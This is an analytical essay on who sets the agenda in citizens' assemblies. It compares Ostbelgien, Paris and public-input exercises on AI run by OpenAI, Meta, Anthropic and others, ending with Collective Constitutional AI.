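Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, has fewer than 80,000 people and its own parliament. In 2019 the parliament created a permanent system with two bodies. The Citizens' Council has 24 members who serve for 18 months, drawn from people who have already taken part in an assembly. It chooses a subject and convenes a separate assembly of up to 50 people, chosen by lot, to study it. Politicians and any resident who collects 100 signatures can suggest subjects, but the council decides. The first three assemblies dealt with nursing care,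 inclusive education and affordable housing.

Parliament must discuss the recommendations in public with the people who wrote them. It can reject a recommendation but must explain why. The council can usefully choose only topics within the regional parliament's powers, so an assembly on Belgium's army, for example, would achieve little. Within those limits, ordinary residents decide what to take up, without needing a minister to agree that it is a problem.

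Paris took the idea of a permanent body from Ostbelgien and gave its members more formal powers. According to *Standing citizens' assembly in Paris*, the 100 members can draft bills for the city council, question it, request reports, set the theme of the city's participatory budget and choose at least one subject a year for themselves. Ville de Paris' *Livret de suivi des mesures citoyennes* (2025) records that the first group of members chose reading, energy-saving renovation and the rules of the street. The council adopted their three "wishes", which state what the council wants but lack the force of a bill.

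The second group wrote a bill. The mayor and her executive offered three subjects (policing, homelessness and advertising in public spaces), and the members picked homelessness. About 40 of them heard more than 30 witnesses, made seven site visits and came up with 43 recommendations. In three further sessions, which were occasionally tense, they and the city's officials went through the recommendations one by one, asking what was possible and how soon. They merged some, discarded others and ended with 20 measures. All 100 members approved the text, and the council passed it in July 2024.

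In Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues' *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Claudia Chwalisz calls this true co-creation and recommends it to other cities. She helped design the Paris assembly, so her praise is not impartial, but the argument is sensible, because officials who have agreed to a measure during the assembly have less reason to shelve it later. The drawback is that they can object before the public has seen what the members first wanted.

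A year later Ville de Paris reported what had become of the measures. Every district now had a commission that follows individual homeless people, and in 2024 these commissions drew up plans for more than 200 cases. Other measures had shrunk. The members had asked for a study that would follow young people leaving care from the age of 17 to 25, but the city was preparing a quick study of them a few months after they left. The members also asked for 3,000 new places in emergency housing. The city listed several buildings it had opened and two more that would together house about 130 people. Emergency housing is the national government's responsibility, so the city could not have met that demand alone.

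The second group also chose its own subject, turning streets into gardens, which led to another wish. So in each of the first two groups, the subject that members chose themselves led to the weaker kind of text. The third group chose from four proposals how Parisians could gain more power to decide. After 44 hearings it produced a bill with 20 measures, Assemblée citoyenne de Paris' *De nouveaux pouvoirs pour décider des Parisiennes et Parisiens* (2025), which the council adopted. One measure lets residents suggest questions for citywide votes. The executive still chooses the question, but it must now explain its choice publicly.

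### Whether members accept the frame they are given

Revel and Pénigaud think the problem is general. They call dependence on sponsors and organising committees the major weakness of citizens' assemblies, and write that members tend to inherit a ready-made question and treat it "almost as if solving a mathematical problem." They do not count cases to support this, and they are promoting an alternative in which an AI system helps large numbers of people reflect on open questions and then summarises their views. But the claim fits Ireland and the Paris bills well, and also the fixed target in France. Ostbelgien is one of very few exceptions.

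People who accept somebody else's question may still answer it in their own way. Pfeffer reviews the few studies on this. Some found that climate assemblies had adopted technical and economic framings of the problem and left out questions of justice. Others described cases where officials had already decided and used a public process to make the decision look legitimate. An older study, by the political scientist John Parkinson, found that a tightly drawn agenda can be based on preferences that many members don't share. In Parkinson's cases, at least, those members still wanted what they had wanted before but had no good opportunity to say so.

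An experiment published by James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson in 2003 suggests when discussion protects people from being swayed by the way an issue is framed. Americans read one of two versions of an article about limits on campaign spending. One version stressed free speech and the other the influence of special interests, and each pushed its readers' opinions in the expected direction. The effect persisted when people discussed the issue with others who had read the same version, but disappeared in groups where people had read different versions.

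This suggests that an assembly can resist a slanted speaker if it also hears from the other side. Discussion helps much less when everyone has received the same frame, as in an assembly with a single mandate and reading list. It also can't easily produce an option that nobody in the room has heard of.

Fionna Saintraint and Jane Suiter of Dublin City University look for more direct evidence in *Beyond Issue Selection*. They use surveys of people who sat in Irish assemblies between 2012 and 2023 to examine how far politicians and officials keep control of the agenda, from the choice of issue to the way organisers frame the problem. Members are well placed to notice a facilitator steering them, but would find it hard to notice that a subject never came up.

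There are good reasons to limit an assembly's question. Britain's climate assembly had such a broad remit that officials doubted whether its members had spent enough time on each issue, and this reduced its influence. Parkinson also found that more open processes gave vaguer results. Pfeffer interviewed 14 people who had organised, commissioned, advised or studied climate assemblies. Those who believed that politicians wanted to act tended to favour a narrow question that would produce usable proposals, while those who saw politicians as the obstacle wanted an open one. Neither approach reliably changes policy. Climate assemblies can lead to more ambitious policy, "but it's been rare," according to the title of a paper listed in Pfeffer (2026), in *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?*

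### Landemore and Lafont on who should have the power

In her 2020 book *Open Democracy*, Landemore proposes that assemblies chosen by lottery set agendas and make laws, while everyone else could send in ideas and call for referendums. She argues that elections share power poorly because voters choose people who stand out, and confident, well-connected and well-off people stand out most easily. A lottery gives everyone the same chance of being chosen, and changing the members often keeps any group from holding power for long.

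An equal chance of being selected can be very small. Each year 80 of the Paris seats go to people on the electoral roll, which gives a voter about one chance in 17,000, or about one in 280 over 60 years of annual assemblies. In Ostbelgien, an assembly of 50 every year would seat roughly one adult in 20 over the same period. In a large country, almost everyone would therefore experience the assembly only through the laws it made.

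In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, the philosopher Cristina Lafont considers the people outside the assembly. She argues that citizens govern themselves only if they can help shape the laws they must obey and can challenge laws they find unreasonable. An assembly's members start out resembling the public, but they spend months learning, and many change their minds while the public doesn't. If the assembly's decision were binding, everyone else would have to obey a view they may not share, from people they did not choose and can't remove. Lafont calls this blind deference. Better deliberation can make it worse, since the members may move further from the public's view.

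Lafont argues that having people like you in an assembly is not enough reason to trust it to reach the conclusion you would have reached. The assembly also contains people unlike you, and they may have been the majority. You could find out only by studying the issue and the arguments yourself, and then you would no longer need to defer to the assembly.

A better reply from Landemore's side is that people defer all the time. Most voters don't know what their representative does in committee, and they obey judges and central bankers they never elected. Lafont can point out that voters can dismiss a representative who betrays them, whereas lottery members go home without facing voters. That is true, but elections come only every four or five years and give voters no way to reject one law and keep the rest. Lottery members also have no re-election to worry about and few favours to repay, which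 makes them harder to influence through a party but also harder to punish.

Lafont would keep assemblies and use them to show the public what people like them think after studying an issue, to challenge existing policy and to force neglected subjects into public debate. Everyone else could then make up their own minds.

A referendum comes close to this arrangement, because the assembly proposes and the whole electorate decides. British Columbia's government agreed in advance to put its assembly's proposal to voters. In 2005, 57.7% supported it, just short of the required 60%. Ontario did the same in 2007, and about 63% of voters rejected its assembly's plan. Surveys in British Columbia found that voters who knew ordinary citizens had written the proposal were more likely to support it. Some of them were probably trusting the assembly's judgment, much as people take advice from a party or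 a newspaper, but no voter in either province had to.

A referendum also gives an assembly more agenda-setting power than it appears to. In British Columbia, 160 people chosen by lot wrote the only alternative on the ballot, which put them in the same position as the regulator who asked for $79 million. This suits Landemore's aims better than Lafont's, because voters who disliked both the old system and the new one could not add a third. In Ireland, politicians could have stopped the assembly's proposal before it reached the ballot.

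Referendums are expensive, however, and no country could hold one on each of 149 proposals. The French members wanted a referendum only on ecocide and their changes to the constitution, but never got it. Parliament's two chambers couldn't agree on the wording of the one constitutional change that Macron put forward. On most subjects, an assembly will only give advice, so Lafont's objection to binding decisions will not apply. The more likely failure, which Peixoto describes, is that people deliberate well and those in power take little notice.

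### Which rules put members in charge of the agenda

Calling an event a "citizens' assembly" guarantees very little about how it is run. The organisers of the February 2026 march in London used the name for table discussions among whoever had turned up. Even a permanent assembly may not frame its own question. The Paris assembly is written into the council's rules and gets new members every year or so, but the subjects of its bills have come from a list.

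The most important rule lets members, or people chosen in the same way, pick the subject. Ostbelgien's system shows that this can work without producing vague results, because a council chooses a narrow subject and another body has months to study it. The council can also take suggestions from residents who were never in the lottery, which slightly eases Lafont's concern for people outside the assembly.

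A government that sets the subject can still let members rewrite the question after they have learned about the subject. Members need enough time to do this and some control over the list of witnesses. It would also help if the staff who run the sessions answered to the members or an independent body, rather than to the officials whose policies are under discussion. *Gatekeepers or Guardians?*, an article on how governments manage these processes, recommends examining what happens before the members meet and after the assembly ends, since a process can look inclusive while shifting little power.

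An assembly's proposals need a guaranteed route to a decision after the members go home. A duty to put them to a legislative vote or a referendum is stronger than a duty to reply, and either duty is stronger than a president's promise. The guarantee must also cover subjects the members choose themselves. If Paris guaranteed a bill each year on one subject the members chose, they would have more power over the agenda than if the mayor gave them a longer list of subjects.

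Organisers can also consult the public before the lottery. In central Oregon, they used Polis, an online platform where people submit statements and vote on one another's, and then chose the impacts of AI as the subject of an assembly due to begin in December 2026. They planned seven community conversations to narrow that subject. Residents could influence the choice, but the organisers made the final decision.

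## Alignment assemblies and company forums on AI

The organisers in central Oregon used an online vote to prepare for an assembly. Many other public processes on AI have taken place entirely online, which lets thousands of people in dozens of countries take part. The results of the largest were intended for a company, which, unlike a government, does not have to face voters if it ignores the participants.

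### The Collective Intelligence Project

In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project made the case for alignment assemblies in *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*. It argued that, by default, technologists build AI, investors choose what gets built, regulators handle the risks, and everyone hopes the result will be good for the public. The organisation proposed that within months it would take public input directly to the few companies, investors and officials who make the decisions. It expected its first attempts to be "imperfect and flawed."

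An "assembly" here is any gathering of ordinary people, online or otherwise. It doesn't have to involve selection by lottery, meetings over several weekends or even discussion. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists five pilots for 2023. In one, policymakers considered what generative AI would do to democracy. In another, Creative Commons, which publishes licences for sharing creative work, asked how to respond when companies train AI on that work. In a third, Anthropic trained a model on principles drawn from the public. The other two pilots were with OpenAI and Taiwan's government.

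The process with OpenAI concerned risk. In June 2023, 1,000 Americans, matched to the population on age, gender, income and region, completed a sentence that began "When it comes to making AI safe for the public". On a website called AllOurIdeas, they chose between two endings at a time and could add their own. The site then ranked all the endings by how often people chose each one.

According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), the organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements and participants wrote 44. The organisers chose their statements to produce results that would help researchers design tests of AI models. They removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they could not act on, and gave as an example of the last a statement that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL." So some people could not give the answer they wanted,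 "not at all", as in the imaginary referendum on releasing a model in June or September.

Participants still changed the focus of the exercise. They wrote only a third of the statements but all of the top five, and the highest-ranked was about people relying on AI without understanding it. They most wanted oversight and regulation, which a test of a model can't provide, so the organisers added recommendations on monitoring models after release, enforcing rules on misuse and holding regular public forums.

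The ranking also complicates the evidence from message testing, where messages about jobs did well and those about extinction did badly. Of 15 categories of concern, "advanced AI", which included AI taking over, came sixth, ahead of the category that included lost jobs. The wording of individual statements may explain some of the difference. People may also rank a danger highly without feeling moved to campaign about it.

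Choosing between pairs of statements isn't deliberation, because nobody has to listen to anyone else. Only six of the 1,000 participants went on to a discussion with OpenAI, where they could ask questions, and the organisers picked them from the first people to express interest. One of the six learned there that chatbots don't generally learn directly from their conversations with users, and wished somebody had made this public.

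OpenAI attended that discussion, considered the results and responded, as it had promised. In its response, it agreed that over-reliance needed more thorough testing and clearer explanation, and pointed to work already under way, but it did not name a decision that would change. When recruiting participants, the organisers had said that the process would inform decisions at leading AI companies. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister and a member of the alignment assemblies team, later said that the 1,000 participants had set the agenda of the follow-up discussion (Tang's published transcripts). That is a fair description of the discussion, but the organisers had chosen the survey's question.

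Taiwan had a better-established route from public input to policy. In an interview published by the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang credited vTaiwan, a volunteer community that runs public consultations, with half a dozen laws and regulations, including rules for Uber. The 2023 alignment assembly asked how the government and its ideas competition should respond to generative AI, covering copyright, payment for creators, bias and public services. The Collective Intelligence Project announced that the results would directly structure the competition and enter government policy over the following year, a more definite promise than OpenAI had made.

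### How Polis works

vTaiwan uses Polis, software whose development followed the Occupy and Tahrir Square protests. An organiser posts a question with some opening statements. Visitors vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each statement, and can add short statements for others to vote on. The software does not analyse what the statements mean. It compares voting records, places people who vote alike near one another on a map, and then divides the map into groups, usually two or three.

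Polis shows how each group voted, which distinguishes statements that would get the same result in an ordinary poll. Suppose 100 people vote, 60 in one group and 40 in another. Everyone in the larger group supports the first statement and no one in the smaller group does, so it gets 60%. The second statement also gets 60%, but from 36 people in the larger group and 24 in the smaller. The second is a better starting point for a compromise because it has majority support in both groups.

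Polis lets participants set some of the agenda, since they can add options the organiser never considered. But the organiser still writes the question and opening statements, and can remove contributions.

### OpenAI's ten experiments

In another Ministry of Digital Affairs interview, Tang said a long conversation with Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI had eventually led to the company's grant programme. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would each involve at least 500 people in deciding how AI systems should behave. The results would not bind the company, "at least for now", and OpenAI cared less about the answers than about improving the methods.

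OpenAI wrote that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems need strong public oversight. But it limited the grants to the behaviour of models, on the grounds that it could test a model that followed the public's advice against one that didn't. It suggested eight questions, including when a chatbot should give medical advice or emotional support. Teams could write their own questions within the same limits, so the programme didn't cover whether to release a model at all.

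OpenAI and outside experts chose the ten teams from applicants in 113 countries. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises the lessons, several of which suggest that such a process is hard to run cheaply. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day. People recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI. A Philippine team struggled because speech-recognition software handled Tagalog and other local languages badly. But one team produced guidelines on chatbots' answers, including answers about vaccines, that more than 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported.

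When VentureBeat asked whether the programme was more than public relations, Teddy Lee of OpenAI said it was partly a way for the company to see its own blind spots. OpenAI also announced a team to build public input into its models, and later consulted the public on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave.

### The Recursive Public

Chatham House, a British think tank, ran one of the ten experiments jointly with vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones et al., 2023) argues that AI changes too fast for a single consultation. It proposes a continuing series in which one group identifies priorities, further groups examine the difficult ones, and the results go back to everybody.

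About 1,000 people joined: 528 in an international group, 327 in a youth group and 212 in Taiwan. The team recruited the international group through its contacts, social media and newsletters, including one from Effective Altruism London. About half of this group lived in Britain, about half worked in or around AI, and nearly two-thirds were men. The team had a principled reason for recruiting this way, because vTaiwan tries to include everyone with a stake in a decision and doesn't require a representative sample. But the international group still looked rather like the field that critics call unrepresentative.

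The international group used Polis to say what mattered most in AI governance. Of its 389 statements, 307 (79%) reached at least 70% agreement. The youth group considered a narrower question, whether an AI system's answers on subjects such as women's rights should depend on local law and culture. Only two of its 51 statements reached 70% agreement. Devine and colleagues conclude that consensus on broad questions may not hold for narrower decisions.

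Broad statements are easier to accept. In the international group, 77 people agreed and three disagreed that the public needs educating about the benefits and limits of generative AI. The young people voted 207 to 55 against giving different answers on women's rights in different countries, but 144 to 106 in favour of AI tools reflecting local traditions in very religious countries. A company would find it hard to write a single rule that satisfied both majorities.

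But the two groups differed in their members as well as their questions. The Taiwanese group discussed the same narrow question as the young people and reached 70% agreement on 43 of its 75 statements (57%). So who takes part may matter as much as how narrow the question is.

The team wanted participants to set the agenda, and for one stage they did. The international group could raise any priority it liked, and it gave a lot of attention to the environment, which none of OpenAI's eight questions mentioned. At the next stage, however, most participants were in the other groups, which discussed a narrow question taken almost word for word from the list supplied by OpenAI, their funder.

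vTaiwan's consultations usually lead to a decision by Taiwan's parliament. This one led to a report for OpenAI. Devine and colleagues call for "connecting deliberations to power", and propose a follow-up in which participants would have limited power over one concrete decision by a company.

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has consulted more people on AI and related technology than any other company described here. Meta's own list of its Community Forums begins in 2022:

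| Date | Subject | People | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Climate misinformation | 257 | 5 |
| December 2022 | Bullying and harassment in virtual worlds | 6,488 | 32 |
| October 2023 | Principles for generative AI | 1,545 | 4 |
| October 2024 | How AI agents should deal with users | 887 | 5 |
| November 2025 | How people want to use AI agents (with five other companies) | 503 | 2 |

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab helps run the forums, using a method called Deliberative Polling. A sample of the population fills in a survey, reads briefing material and discusses it in online groups of eight to ten, moderated by software. Participants put questions to a panel of experts and then fill in the survey again. Meta receives the results and a summary of the main themes. Participants can say whatever they like in discussion, but other people write the proposals in the survey.

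Meta also picks the subject. In a stage it calls "agenda setting", it looks for questions that are significant, difficult and broader than a single product. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), the first question put to the 2024 forum was how AI agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences for users". This wording presupposes that agents should be proactive, so a participant who didn't want an agent to act without being asked would have had to argue against the question itself.

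*Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) gives Meta's account of the 2023 results. Most participants in each country thought AI had had a positive effect, and more thought so after the discussions. Majorities also accepted chatbots that remember past conversations or seem human, as long as users know about it. Opinion on some questions shifted by as much as 20.5%. Surveys taken before and after a discussion can't by themselves distinguish its effect from ordinary changes of mind, which OpenAI's teams had found were common.

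Meta says less about how it used the findings. Broxmeyer, the company's governance director, wrote that its teams had been reviewing them and that they could help to plan future work. In its overview of the forums, Meta names only one product change, "mute assist", a speech-detection tool for public virtual worlds, which it credits to the 2022 forum. But according to Meta's page on that forum, the discussion concentrated on closed virtual spaces, so it is hard to tell how directly the tool followed from participants' answers.

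The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that designed and ran the 2023 forum, assessed such forums and found that they were feasible and well informed and produced "concrete and actionable recommendations" (BIT's article). BIT was well placed to know how the discussions had gone, but it was judging its own work for a paying client.

### Six companies and one forum

The November 2025 forum brought Meta together with Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the participants, from India and the United States, favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to these riskier uses if an agent had to protect privacy and get approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms instead of guessing.

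This forum had better checks than a company could provide alone. Academics and non-profits, including the Collective Intelligence Project, reviewed the briefing material for balance, and some answered participants' questions. The Collective Intelligence Project had also announced that it was a partner in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, so it was not a complete outsider.

The companies' responses were general. Cohere's chief AI officer said that the results underscored the importance of areas the company was already focusing on. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* expresses hope that the forum can be a blueprint for further collaboration, but doesn't name any decision that the forum changed. The lab announced another forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of subjects.

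The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also planned an invitation-only symposium with industry in July 2026. Its *Understanding AI Adoption* (2026) lists trust in AI and the obstacles to adopting it among the symposium's subjects. This is not improper, and companies could learn from it why people refuse their products. But the lab organises the forums, publishes the results and works with the companies on getting more people to use AI, which is a good reason for someone else to evaluate the forums.

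Google DeepMind has tested a process that takes much less of people's time. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, built AI agents that interview people and then argue for them in a discussion with other agents. They began with simulated people and an open question about governing large groups of AI agents. The agents representing these simulated people agreed as early as the rules allowed. To get realistic disagreement, the researchers instead had the agents divide a budget among four priorities, which the researchers had chosen. In both this study and the Recursive Public, agreement came easily until the question required trade-offs.

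The researchers then asked 746 people to compare joining a discussion themselves, sending an AI agent, and giving their views to a single AI model that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part themselves, though they liked sending an agent better than using the single model. When people took part directly, the other four speakers were all AI agents, so nobody heard from another member of the public. In the simulations, agents gained more influence when instructed to write at length or cooperate less, so people who knew how to instruct an agent could have an advantage.

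### Panels that no company ran

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety, and a separate programme of public events, the AI Fringe, ran alongside it. The non-profit Connected by Data organised a People's Panel on AI to follow these events, and HVM, a company that specialises in public dialogue, led the discussions. According to HVM's *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023), the Sortition Foundation chose 12 members by lottery, and backers included the Mozilla Foundation.

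The panel spent a week attending talks, questioning experts and discussing what it had heard, and then made seven recommendations. The first one listed in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) is a global governing body for AI that would bring together citizens and others. The Recursive Public's international group had rejected proposals for a global AI agency that same autumn, but wanted a permanent global forum. Neither group's views can be taken to represent those of the public.

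The members had a very open brief, to give their verdict on AI, and they wrote the recommendations themselves. They addressed these to government, industry, universities and civil society together, so each could easily leave the response to the others. Members later spoke at an industry conference and a public event (Connected by Data, *Involving the public in AI policymaking*, 2024). The organisers published an independent evaluation alongside their own report (Connected by Data, 2024), which few of the company forums' organisers appear to have done.

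Governments have started to hold panels too. Belgium convened a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, and the Brussels region chose responsible and sustainable digital technology as the subject of its fourth citizens' climate assembly. Hannaert (2026), in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*, reports that about 65 residents were due to meet in autumn 2026 and make recommendations to the regional government. FARI, an AI institute run by two Brussels universities, joined the group of experts that advises the assembly and monitors its quality.

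Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, asked residents how its government should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 people chosen by lottery met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Together they spent more than 1,000 hours on the work, or about 25 each. The question was much narrower than the future of AI, but the county can act on nearly all of the recommendations.

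Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has also run a deliberation on questions that did not come from a company. In October 2025 it asked 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado about proposals in Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. The law's drafters had already set the range of options. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that it compared participants with control groups, which helps to show how much of any change in opinion came from the discussions.

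### The five questions applied

| | Risk process with OpenAI, 2023 | Recursive Public, 2023 | Meta's forums, 2022–24 | Six-company forum, 2025 | UK People's Panel, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the question? | Collective Intelligence Project | Participants at first, then a question from OpenAI's list | Meta | The companies and Stanford | Organisers, very broadly |
| Who picks the options and evidence? | Organisers wrote two-thirds of the statements | Organisers wrote the opening statements | Meta, Stanford and outside experts | Stanford and the companies, with outside reviewers | Organisers chose the events; members wrote the recommendations |
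| Who can add or strike out items? | Participants could add; organisers could remove | Participants could add; organisers could remove | Participants only in discussion | Participants only in discussion | Members, in their recommendations |
| Who decides? | OpenAI | OpenAI | Meta | Each company | Governments, companies and others |
| Who must answer? | OpenAI, by its own promise | Nobody | Nobody, though Meta promises updates | Nobody | Nobody |

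Participants had the most control over the agenda in the Recursive Public and the People's Panel, but nobody was obliged to respond to the results of either. OpenAI did promise to respond to the results of the risk process, in which the organisers kept more control over what people could say.

### Participation for show

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation can cite the people it consulted as evidence that its decisions are fair, even if those people had no power over the decisions. The paper classifies participation as work, consultation or justice. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) illustrates participation as work with people whose data trains a model without consent or payment, and participation as consultation with one-off focus groups. Participation as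 justice requires a lasting relationship in which communities help decide whether and how to build a model.

By this standard, the company forums are consultation. Participants discuss how a chatbot or an agent should behave, but someone has already decided to build it. Meta's *Governance Innovation* describes a more recent pilot, Community Alignment, that uses people's preferences to develop Meta's models. This could affect a model more directly than a survey does, but taking part is more like doing work than sharing in the decision.

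Companies have a long record of consulting people without giving them power. *Power to the People?* (Birhane et al., 2022) describes how large American corporations involved office workers in designing computer systems in the 1970s and 1980s. The companies wanted better products at lower cost, and often got them. The workers did not necessarily benefit and were very unlikely to gain power. Mute assist fits this pattern, since it may have made Meta's virtual worlds more pleasant but gave users no more say over them.

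The organisers reply that pilots have to come first. The Collective Intelligence Project warned that its early processes would be flawed. OpenAI called its experiments "stepping stones", listed participation-washing among the dangers, and said in advance that the results would not bind it. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the company was still working out how to use such input but that "the commitment is very real."

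This is a good reply for 2023, when nobody knew whether a thousand strangers could discuss chatbots usefully online. A company would have been rash to bind itself to the result of an untested method. People who know they are only giving advice can also decide whether it is worth their time. And advice can matter. For example, the risk process drew attention to over-reliance, which had not been the organisers' main concern.

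The reply has weakened over time. Meta called its 2022 forum a proof of concept, yet three years and three forums later the results were still only advice. Meanwhile, the forums have earned the companies some credit. A Tech Policy Press article urging more public participation cites Meta's forums and the six-company forum as examples. Meta points out that forums often deal with long-term questions, so their influence may be slow and spread over many decisions. That is plausible, but outsiders would find such influence almost impossible to check.

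In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) call for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Both writers have worked with the companies. OpenAI thanked Landemore in its two posts on the grant programme, which Tang helped to inspire. An independent assembly could consider whether to build a system, a question no company has put to a forum, but it would have even less influence than a company forum over what the companies do.

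A company could do more without giving up its final say. Before its next forum, Meta could name a decision it has not yet made, let participants change the question, and promise to publish its reasons within six months if it rejects their advice.

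## Writing rules for AI models with public input

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project told 1,002 Americans that they planned to turn the respondents' answers into rules and train a chatbot on those rules. Few company forums have promised participants anything so definite. The result was a collective constitution, a written set of rules for an AI model's behaviour that developers base on public input and use in training.

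The training method, Constitutional AI, starts from a list of principles such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." An AI model compares two answers to the same request and uses a principle to pick the better one. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers more like the preferred ones. In an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people make the comparisons and usually don't write down the values behind their choices. Outsiders can read a written list, criticise it and propose another.

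*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) explains the decisions the researchers made at each step. They also published the votes and their code, which makes it unusually easy to tell the public's choices from the researchers'.

### Who took part and what they saw first

The sample matched the adult US population on age, gender, income and region. The researchers couldn't match it on race because the survey company's tools didn't allow that. They admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read a news article about it in the past four months. In trials without this filter, they had received a lot of low-quality input.

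They assumed the filter would not distort the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT requires much less interest than having both read and talked about the technology recently. The filter probably removed many people who had paid little attention to AI, and chatbots affect them too. Those who remained, like the volunteers for a citizens' assembly, were probably more interested in the subject than most people.

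According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, the request to participants was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants voted on statements on Polis and could add their own after 30 votes. The researchers wrote 21 statements to start with, because an empty page had confused people in earlier trials. They based seven on Anthropic's existing constitution and chose the others to cover a range of views, including one that put free speech above avoiding offence and another that put marginalised communities first.

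Huang and colleagues think their 21 opening statements probably made little difference, since later voters had many others to consider. But at least nine of the 21 reappear in the final constitution, reworded or merged with similar ones, which gives some reason for doubt. Five of those nine came from Anthropic's own rules, so the company's text accounts for some of the overlap between its constitution and the public's. Participants might well have suggested the same things anyway, since almost everyone opposes torture and threatening users.

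Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators reduced the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they could not understand or thought irrelevant. They rewrote statements instead of deleting them where they could. The paper doesn't give the number removed for each reason.

Moderators removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the chatbot had no way to report anything, so a rule in its constitution would have had no effect. That was true of a chatbot in 2023, but an AI agent that can send emails could report a crime, and people disagree about whether it should.

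### From 275 statements to 75 rules

Polis divided the voters into two groups. For each statement, the researchers then calculated a score called group-aware consensus (GAC). They multiplied together, across all the groups, the estimated probability that a member of each group would agree with the statement. With two groups, A and B, the formula is:

GAC = P(agree, given group A) × P(agree, given group B)

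The score runs from 0, when nobody in at least one group agrees, to 1, when everybody in every group does. To be included, a statement had to score about 0.723. Suppose that one group contains 80% of the voters and the other 20%:

| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in the larger group | 98% | 90% |
| Agreement in the smaller group | 60% | 85% |
| Agreement among all voters | 90.4% | 89% |
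| GAC | 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.588 | 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 |
| Result | Fails | Passes |

Statement 1 has slightly more support overall but fails because two-fifths of the smaller group don't agree with it. The formula ignores group size, so the smaller group affects the score as much as the larger one. This protects minorities, as intended, but only those that the software identifies as a group, which it does by their votes on these statements, not by race, religion or income.

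Whether a statement passes also depends on how many groups the software divides voters into. A statement that 88% of every group supports scores 0.774 and passes with two groups, but it scores 0.681 and fails with three, even though nobody has changed their mind.

The number of ideas in Anthropic's own constitution determined how many of the public's ideas were included. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers worked down the public's ranking until they also had 95, which put the threshold at a score of 0.723. They wanted the two documents to be of similar length because they had designed their training process for the existing one, and they acknowledge that there was no correct number. The median statement scored 0.70, just below the threshold.

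The researchers had written two of the statements that failed. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. The two groups of voters disagreed about these, so the formula excluded both, as it should. But the constitution therefore offers the least guidance on the questions where people most need a way to settle disagreements. A chatbot still has to answer when a user asks whether the state should make vaccination compulsory. Huang and colleagues say that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and that in practice such choices need much more human input.

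Three people then merged similar statements so that an idea would not gain extra weight just because many people had typed it without seeing one another's versions. For example, they turned ten statements about objectivity into four. Anthropic's constitution did not limit repetition in this way and used the word "harmless" six times.

Finally, the researchers reworded every statement as an instruction for comparing answers. Most changes were small, but some altered what a statement was about. One participant had written that AI "should only be used as a tool for good", which sounds like a demand on the people who use AI and could have limited companies, armies and governments. The researchers merged it with two other statements into a rule for comparing two chatbot answers and choosing the one "most oriented towards the good".

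### How the public's model differed

The public constitution had 75 principles and Anthropic's had 58, and they shared about half of their ideas. The public constitution put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. It also more often described what a model should do, while Anthropic's focused on what to avoid.

The two lists also differ on catastrophic risk. The last 15 of Anthropic's principles concern threats to humanity or an AI system's own desires, identity and power, including one on self-preservation and self-replication. The public constitution has only a few comparable rules, such as those against ruling humans and threatening humanity. This difference supports the argument that people need to learn about a technical subject before they set an agenda for it. The participants received no briefing on these dangers and did not discuss the statements with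 one another. Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion could have produced a more considered result.

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. They tested both models for social bias with questions that don't contain enough information to answer. For instance, a question might mention an old man and a young man and ask which of them was bad with phones. A model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, especially disability.

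The two models did equally well at language (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, they slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution, by 22 points on a rating scale like the one for chess players. That corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. (The paper's text calls this score harmlessness and its table calls it harmfulness, so the direction is not certain.)

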